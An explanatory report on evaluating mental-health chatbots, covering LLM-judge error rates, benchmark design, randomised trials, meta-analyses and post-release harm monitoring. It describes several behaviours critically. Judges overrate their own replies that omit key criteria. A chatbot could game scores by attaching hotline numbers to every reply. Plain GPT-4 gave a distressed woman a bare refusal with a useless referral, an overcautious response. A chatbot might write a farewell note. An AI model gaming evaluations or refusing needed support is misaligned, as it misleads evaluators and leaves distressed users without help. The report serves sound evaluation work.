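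LLM judges can overrate replies that leave out something important. Rein and colleagues gave 22 models pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply was the model's own and the other was a clinician's, which met a criterion the model's reply had missed. When the models weren't told the criterion or which reply was their own, they chose the clinician's reply only about 10% of the time. When given the criterion, they could usually pick the reply that met it. A developer who only asks a judge which reply is better may therefore reward omissions the test should catch.

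Written criteria help, but even a judge that has them makes mistakes, like the one that overlooked crisis numbers in the comparison with clinician-written rules. Suppose a judge catches a share *s* of bad replies and wrongly fails a share *f* of good ones. If *p* is the true failure rate, then

measured failure rate = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

The table applies this to two invented judges. The strict judge catches 95% of bad replies and fails 10% of good ones. The lenient judge catches 70% of bad replies and fails 1% of good ones.

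| True failure rate | Measured by the strict judge | Measured by the lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 7.9% |
| 40% | 44.0% | 28.6% |

With the strict judge, a chatbot that fails 1% of the time appears to fail almost 11% of the time, for the same reason that most alarms about rare crises are false. A company could report a fall from 18.5% to 7.9% by switching to the lenient judge, without changing the chatbot. If the true failure rate fell from 10% to 1%, the rate measured with the strict judge would fall only from 18.5% to 10.9%.

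A developer who knows both error rates can recover the true rate as (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). When failures are rare, though, a small error in *f* can greatly distort the estimate. If the strict judge fails 11% of good replies and the developer assumes 10%, a true failure rate of 1% would be estimated as 2.2%. Clinicians should therefore read every conversation that a judge marks as dangerous, along with a random sample of those it passes.

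Such errors make the lowest figures in Transluce's test less certain. If its judges wrongly flagged 1% of good conversations, that would account for about half of a measured rate of 2%. These errors could hardly explain the difference between 36% and 69%.

In DistressBench, the most lenient of the three judges scored replies about 13 percentage points higher than the strictest. When the team replaced all three judges, the average score fell by 4.5 points, but the ranking of the models barely changed. Rankings are therefore more trustworthy than scores.

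The three judges together agreed with individual clinicians slightly better (a kappa of 0.73) than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.64). A majority vote reduces the effect of individual mistakes, so this doesn't show that the judges are better than clinicians. The comparison also covers only single criteria. When the team asked clinicians whether they would send a whole reply to the user, their agreement was close to chance, so it remains uncertain whether a higher score means a better reply.

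Even a perfect score needs scrutiny. October Health's *mental health concern recognition* reports that the company's companion chatbot passed all 100 invented cases. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and the main judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family. Even if every verdict was right, the true failure rate on similar cases could still be as high as about 3%. The company acknowledges that the test didn't include the complete product or its memory of earlier turns.

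### Scores that reward a hotline number

A chatbot can easily meet a criterion about crisis resources by adding a hotline number to every reply, though for most users in distress the right reply may not include one. DistressBench would hardly detect this habit, because 714 of its 718 conversations have at least one criterion about resources. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which presents a test that the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts, notes that most such tests have concentrated on emergencies.

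An average score can also understate the harm in a reply that is partly helpful. If a chatbot gives a crisis number and then writes a farewell note, credit for the number can partly offset the penalty for the note. A developer can prevent this by failing any reply with dangerous content, whatever else it contains. October Health's test checks separately for this kind of harm.

Long replies also have more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2's final replies had a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model. When Rein and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, because a safety plan takes space, but someone in acute distress may not be able to take in 747 words. Meta, which makes the three highest-scoring models, bought nearly half of Scale AI in 2025. The same three models led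 when the team used judges from other companies, so bias in Meta's judge doesn't explain their lead.

A better test would give credit for a referral only when the user needs one, and more credit when the referral addresses why the user hasn't called anyone. It would also include simulated users like the woman who set a place at dinner for her dead brother, and fail any reply that gave her only a crisis number.

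## Measuring whether real users become less anxious

A chatbot can score well with simulated users and still leave real people as anxious as before. To find out whether it reduces anxiety, researchers have to measure real users' anxiety over time and compare it with that of people who received a different intervention or none.

### Why improvement alone proves little

In *Generative AI–Powered Mental Wellness Chatbot for College Student Mental Wellness*, Reyes-Portillo, So and colleagues (2025) gave 50 American students a week's access to Wayhaven, a chatbot that draws on several established therapies. All the students had raised scores on a short screening test for anxiety or depression. Their average anxiety fell significantly, and most liked the chatbot. But everyone got Wayhaven, so the study can't show how they would have felt a week later without it.

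Many would probably have felt better anyway. Anxiety rises and falls, and a study that admits only people with high scores will catch some of them in an unusually bad week. Statisticians call the later drop regression to the mean. If *μ* is the average score in the population the participants come from, *x* is the participants' own average at the start, and *r* is the correlation between two measurements of the same people, then

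expected later score = *μ* + *r*(*x* − *μ*).

Wayhaven's students averaged 14 on the GAD-7 at the start. If we assume that students in general average 6 and that first and second scores have a correlation of 0.7, a group selected for an average of 14 would average 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 11.6 the second time, a fall of 2.4 points without any treatment. In a study with no comparison group, a fall of this size would look like success.

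Real people in comparison groups also become less distressed or anxious. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested a chatbot called overit against questionnaires alone. Of the people who only filled in questionnaires and answered again a week later, 68.5% were less distressed. In McFadyen and colleagues' trial of the CBT app Limbic Care, the comparison group viewed a digital workbook for an average of 16 minutes over six weeks, and its average GAD-7 score fell by 3.1 points.

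### Designing a fair comparison

The comparison group determines what a trial can show. If the comparison group waits or only fills in questionnaires, lower anxiety among chatbot users shows that offering the chatbot is better than offering nothing. The cause could be the therapy, the chance to write about a problem, or the hope that comes with getting help. If the comparison group gets a workbook with the same exercises, a difference in anxiety shows what the conversation adds. Comparing a therapeutic chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT can show whether the therapeutic design is better.

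As in the trials before surgery, participants' expectations can affect how they rate their own anxiety. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, designed a trial that can separate the effects of expectations from those of the treatment. In it, 263 adults with social anxiety received feedback written by either a human or an AI, with psychologists checking the AI's text. The researchers told some participants truthfully who had written their feedback and misled others.

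A chat can bring brief relief without lasting change. A trial should therefore measure anxiety right after a chat and again weeks later, preferably after people have stopped using the chatbot.

Dropouts can distort the result, especially if they leave because the chatbot upset them. In the breakup trial, 79 of the 121 people assigned to the overit chatbot answered a week later, and 67 of those 79 had improved. That is 85% of those who answered, but 55% of everyone assigned to overit if none of the others improved. The true figure is probably in between. Similar shares of both groups dropped out, which is reassuring, though their reasons may have differed between the groups.

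An average can also hide people who got worse. If 60 of 100 users improve by five points, 25 stay the same and 15 get worse by five points, the average anxiety score falls by 2.25 points and the chatbot looks mildly helpful. A trial should report how many people in each group worsened by an amount chosen in advance, since some people get worse without any chatbot. If the changes in the Limbic trial followed a bell curve, the averages and spreads imply that roughly one in 20 people in each group worsened by four or more points on the GAD-7.

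### Two meta-analyses that disagree about anxiety

*Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 trials and found a small effect on anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of ten randomised trials published six months later, in November, found practically no effect on anxiety.

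In the table, a negative effect means that chatbot users had fewer symptoms than the comparison group. Yuan and colleagues used the effect size *d*, and Gong and colleagues used *g*, which corrects *d* for small samples.

| Outcome | Meta-analysis | Trials | People | Effect | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety at the end of treatment | Yuan and colleagues | 8 | 1,161 | −0.029 | −0.145 to 0.087 |
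| Anxiety at the end of treatment | Gong and colleagues | 25 | 4,158 | −0.26 | −0.37 to −0.14 |
| Anxiety at a later follow-up | Gong and colleagues | 8 | 1,185 | −0.19 | −0.43 to 0.04 |
| Depression at the end of treatment | Yuan and colleagues | 10 | 1,301 | −0.40 | −0.62 to −0.17 |
| Depression at the end of treatment | Gong and colleagues | 27 | 4,247 | −0.55 | −0.70 to −0.40 |

The disagreement comes partly from who was in the trials. Gong and colleagues left out two trials because they included people without symptoms of anxiety or depression at the start. One studied adults in Malawi and the other studied women in the United States who had recently given birth. These two trials supplied 639 of the 1,161 people in Yuan and colleagues' anxiety analysis. People who aren't anxious can't become much less anxious, so including them pulls the average effect towards zero.

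The calculations differ too. Yuan and colleagues compared the groups' final scores. Gong and colleagues compared the groups' changes in score and divided by the spread of those changes, which is usually narrower than the spread of the scores themselves. When a trial didn't report the correlation between starting and final anxiety scores, they assumed it was 0.67. At that correlation, dividing by the narrower spread is enough to make an effect look about 23% larger.

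The two results are fairly close in practical terms. Given the spread of scores in the Limbic trial, an effect of −0.26 is about one point on the 21-point GAD-7, and the most favourable value in Yuan and colleagues' plausible range is about 0.6 points. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, cite about 3.7 points as the smallest change that matters to a patient. Some people could still have improved by much more than the one-point average.

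Gong and colleagues also tested how consistent their result was by removing the three trials that differed most from the rest. The results of the remaining trials were almost perfectly consistent. But removing outliers always makes the remaining results more consistent, so this is weak evidence that the next trial will show the same effect.

Neither meta-analysis establishes much about chatbots that run on language models. Eight of the ten chatbots in the November analysis were retrieval-based, meaning they picked replies from a prepared collection. The other two generated their own text, and only one of their trials, with 247 Chinese adults, contributed to the anxiety result. Yuan and colleagues updated their search in August 2026 and found no further eligible trials, although the Limbic trial seems to fit their criteria.

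Gong and colleagues analysed "AI-based" chatbots separately and found no clear effect on anxiety (−0.16, with a plausible range of −0.39 to 0.07). Chatbots with fixed rules did somewhat better (−0.33), but the difference could be due to chance. The "AI-based" group includes any chatbot that uses machine learning to interpret what people type, so it is much broader than language models. Most earlier reviews have the same limitation, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*.

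### Why depression might improve more than anxiety

Yuan and colleagues suggest that chatbots have mostly left out the part of CBT that anxious people need. A chatbot can easily help depressed people plan enjoyable or useful activities, which often benefits them. But many anxiety disorders respond best to exposure, where people gradually face what they fear until it frightens them less, and only one of the ten trials used this method.

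Exposure therapy is hard to automate safely. A therapist can see that a patient is starting to panic and make the next step easier, while a chatbot usually has only the patient's words. If the step is too hard, the patient may become more frightened. But a chatbot that only comforts people and discusses their thoughts may never help them find out that they can cope with the fear, which is also the argument against unlimited reassurance.

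This explanation is plausible, but the effect on depression may be smaller than it appears. The smaller trials in the November analysis tended to show larger benefits for depression, which can happen when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished. A statistical test for this pattern was positive, though such tests are unreliable with only ten trials.

### Trials of chatbots that run on language models

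McFadyen and colleagues compared the Limbic Care app with a workbook that taught the same CBT exercises. They recruited 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression and paid them for completing surveys, but not for using either product. Over six weeks, people opened the app 9.6 times on average and spent 61 minutes in it, compared with 3.9 times and 16 minutes for the workbook. The real gap may be smaller, since about one in ten people printed the workbook and could have read it on paper.

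People used the app nearly four times as much as the workbook, but got no extra relief from it. Average anxiety fell by 2.5 points with the app and 3.1 with the workbook, and depression fell by 2.7 in both groups. The workbook group started about one point higher on the GAD-7, so it had slightly more room to improve. According to the analysis, a difference between the groups of more than one point over the six weeks is unlikely in either direction. But because the trial had no waiting-list group, it can't show whether both products helped or neither did.

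Users who completed more of the app's guided sessions, which are modelled on therapy sessions, became less anxious than other users. But they chose to do those sessions, so they may have been more motivated. Limbic employs members of the research team and wrote the workbook that the trial compared with the app. The company had an incentive to make the workbook weak, so the app's lack of an advantage over it is more convincing.

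Therabot, a chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College, produced a much better result. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) summarises its trial with 210 adults who had depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. Participants used it for an average of 6.2 hours, and their anxiety fell by 31%. The comparison group was on a waiting list.

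The breakup trial involved a single conversation of about 20 minutes with Overit, a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Overit asked people about the breakup, identified a belief such as "I'm not good enough", questioned it and helped them consider other explanations. To stop the chatbot from simply agreeing with users, Menzel and colleagues gave the model instructions for one phase of the conversation at a time. A second call to the model checked whether the user had reached certain milestones, such as considering a different interpretation.

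Kuta and colleagues compared ChatMind, a chatbot for solution-focused therapy, which concentrates on small steps towards a goal, with ordinary ChatGPT and with no chatbot. Participants in both chatbot groups were meant to have nine conversations over three weeks. Depression scores fell by about 2.5 points more in each chatbot group than in the group without a chatbot, but the differences in anxiety could be due to chance.

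In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues describe a pilot with 60 Afghan women. One group talked for an hour to GPT-4 without special instructions, another talked to GPT-4 instructed to listen supportively, and the third waited. The women filled in both parts of the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale (HADS) beforehand and a week afterwards. The combined score ranges from 0 to 42.

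| Trial | Comparison | When measured | Result for anxiety or distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limbic Care (McFadyen and colleagues) | Digital workbook | 6 weeks | GAD-7 fell 2.5 points with the app, 3.1 with the workbook |
| Therabot (Im and Woo) | Waiting list | 4 weeks | Large effect on anxiety in favour of Therabot (about 0.84) |
| Overit (Menzel and colleagues) | Questionnaires only | 7 days; about 5 weeks | Effect on breakup distress of 0.70, then 0.26, in favour of overit |
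| ChatMind (Kuta and colleagues) | No chatbot; ChatGPT | 3 weeks | No clear effect on anxiety against no chatbot (0.37); no clear difference from ChatGPT (0.11) |
| Supportive GPT-4 (Sahab and colleagues) | Plain GPT-4; waiting list | 1 week | HADS total fell 2.6 with supportive GPT-4, rose 3.2 with plain GPT-4 and 1.7 on the waiting list |

### Explaining the different results

The comparison group probably explains much of the difference in results. Therabot and overit did well against no treatment, whereas Limbic Care was compared with a workbook. An app that is better than nothing may be no better than a self-help booklet. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in the November meta-analysis chatbots reduced depression more in trials that compared them with books (−0.53) than in trials that compared them with waiting lists (−0.19). One would expect the opposite. The trials with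 books mostly involved students, and the largest trial with a waiting list was the one in Malawi, so the participants may have mattered more than the comparison.

People with more severe symptoms have more room to improve. Therabot's participants had a disorder or were at high risk of one, while people in the Limbic trial started with an average GAD-7 score of only 9 or 10. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment. In Gong and colleagues' analysis, people who also had another problem, such as diabetes or frequent headaches, benefited more (−0.41) than people with anxiety or depression alone (−0.15).

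The trials also measured different things. Menzel and colleagues measured distress over one breakup, the same breakup users discussed with the chatbot. The GAD-7 measures worry in general, and a person who has made peace with an ex-partner may still worry about money. Overit's advantage had shrunk after about five weeks, mainly because the comparison group kept improving. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway. That would still help people by making them feel better sooner, but the breakups had happened almost 18 months earlier on average, so the trial provides little evidence about the first weeks after a breakup.

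Overit users also saw a personal "recovery score" that the comparison group did not. People who had just read that they were partly recovered may have rated themselves accordingly.

The ChatMind trial was too small to settle whether its therapeutic chatbot is better for anxiety than ChatGPT. Its results are compatible with a moderate advantage for ChatMind and with a smaller one for ChatGPT. The text also reports that 64% of the ChatMind group completed the final survey, while a table lists 66% as having dropped out, perhaps because the two figures use different definitions. If the table is right, the result for ChatMind is based on very few people.

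### How little the trials reveal about rare harm

The safety results of the Limbic trial may reassure developers. Every week, the researchers asked participants whether they had any new physical or mental health problems. About 37% of app users and 38% of workbook users reported at least one, and none of the problems met the formal definition of serious. Users also rated 1,222 conversations and marked only one as harmful, but a therapist who read it judged the chatbot's behaviour harmless.

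But the question covered everything from injuries and infections to quarrels at home, and so many unrelated problems in both groups could hide a real difference. The figures are compatible with the app causing problems for about seven extra people in every 100, or preventing them for about ten.

Serious events are a separate matter, because there were none to compare. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events among *n* people is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

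*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

For the 322 people assigned to the app, the limit is about 0.9%. A product with a million users could therefore have up to 9,000 serious events in six weeks without contradicting the trial. The true number is probably far lower, but the trial can't show that. The calculation also assumes that the researchers heard about every event. About 17% of app users didn't complete the final survey, and someone in hospital might well be among them.

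Trials also tend to exclude the people most likely to come to harm, as the Limbic trial and Spring Health's wellness pilot did. Researchers have good ethical reasons for this, but results from lower-risk participants don't show that a chatbot open to everyone is safe. The five trials enrolled only adults, although many of the lawsuits concern teenagers.

Many trials barely looked for harm. Im and Woo reviewed 14 studies of CBT chatbots, and their table lists safety as "not reported" for 13 of them. The entry for the other, Therabot, describes a crisis-detection procedure but gives no count of events. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a scoping review, attributes the lack of safety research on older chatbots largely to their scripts, which left little room for unexpected, dangerous replies. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model that writes its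 own replies.

Trials would have to be very large to detect rare harm. If one in 1,000 people had a serious crisis during a trial without a chatbot, and the chatbot doubled that rate, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Few universities could run such a trial, so most evidence about rare harm will have to come from products already in use.

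### Monitoring after release

News reports can give early warning of harms that no trial was designed to detect. Chung and colleagues reviewed 71 articles, all published within four months, from September 2025 to January 2026.

But journalists learn about some cases much more easily than others. Of the 45 articles for which the reviewers recorded information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Lawsuits provide names, documents and chat logs, and families are most likely to sue after a death. Only four of the 71 articles mentioned that something other than the chatbot might explain what happened, and more than half gave no information about the person's earlier mental health.

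The review's percentages are of articles, not people, so a case that many newspapers reported counts several times. For example, 19 of the 21 articles about minors (90%) concerned a death, but this doesn't mean that 90% of the reported cases were fatal, let alone that 90% of young people who run into trouble with a chatbot die. Chung and colleagues searched only for articles in English and French and screened only the first 100 results of each search, so they will have missed some cases.

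Worldwide, about nine in 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, roughly 81,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of them would have written to it in their last days. A chatbot could cause or prevent hundreds of deaths without visibly changing that total, and it would be impossible to tell from one of these users' chat logs which had happened.

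Companies can see far more than journalists. OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of suicidal planning, and the makers of Ash had clinicians check conversations that their detector missed. But these findings cover what people typed and how the chatbot replied. A company normally doesn't learn whether the person slept, called a friend or went to hospital. OpenAI also estimated that undesired replies fell, which may have helped many people, but that estimate doesn't measure their health.

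Hospitals could supply some of the missing evidence by asking patients about chatbot use, as the clinic in Essen did. Researchers could then compare patients who arrive in a crisis with similar patients who don't. Heavy chatbot use would probably be more common among the patients in crisis, but this wouldn't prove that it harmed them, because people also turn to chatbots when they are already getting worse. Companies could produce better evidence by giving a random selection of users a new safeguard first and comparing them with those who get it later.

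### Testing one safeguard at a time

Trials like these mostly test whole products. If Limbic Care's users had done better than the workbook group, the trial could not have shown whether its safety filter, its exercises or its friendly tone was responsible. Researchers have switched single guardrails on and off with simulated users, as in the tests of MindGuard and EmoGuard, but rarely with real people.

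Koko's 2019 trial is an exception. Some users' referrals came with an added exchange about obstacles, but the trial measured whether people used crisis services, not whether they became less anxious.

The pilot with Afghan women comes closest to measuring this for a modern chatbot, because both versions ran on GPT-4 and differed only in their instructions. The supportive version was instructed to avoid judgment and intrusive questions, and never to prompt a woman to recall traumatic memories. When a woman mentioned feeling depressed, it expressed sympathy, recommended professional help and offered to keep talking. In Sahab and colleagues' example, plain GPT-4 said it couldn't provide the help she needed and that she should talk to a professional or someone she trusted.

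That is a refusal with a referral, and the referral was nearly useless in Afghanistan, which had about one psychiatrist or psychologist for every 190,000 people in 2016. Sahab and colleagues think the lack of empathy may explain why the plain version's users got worse. Those users' scores rose by 3.2 points, but scores on the waiting list rose by 1.7, and with 20 women in each group the difference could easily be chance. The plain group also started with the lowest average score and finished almost level with the waiting list. The study gives stronger evidence that the supportive instructions helped than that plain GPT-4 did harm.

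Even this pilot changed several instructions at once, so it can't show which one mattered. It also tested one hour of conversation with educated, English-speaking women, and neither chatbot kept a memory of what they had told it. The result justifies running a larger trial before anyone copies the prompt.

A company with many users could run a cleaner test. It could compare two responses that clinicians consider equally acceptable, since turning off crisis detection for half the users would be unethical. For instance, when the system can't tell whether "I can't take it anymore" refers to a breakup or to life itself, it could give half the users a crisis number immediately and ask the other half directly about suicide before giving the number in the same message. The company could ask everyone how anxious they feel at the end of the chat, then send a GAD-7 and a question about contact with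 other people a month later.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in anxiety, such a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to answer the last questionnaire. An average of 22% of participants dropped out of the trials that Gong and colleagues reviewed, so the company should recruit at least 2,000 people for each group. It should probably recruit many more, because people in a crisis may be harder to reach a month later. ChatGPT has enough users in distress to fill both groups within a day.
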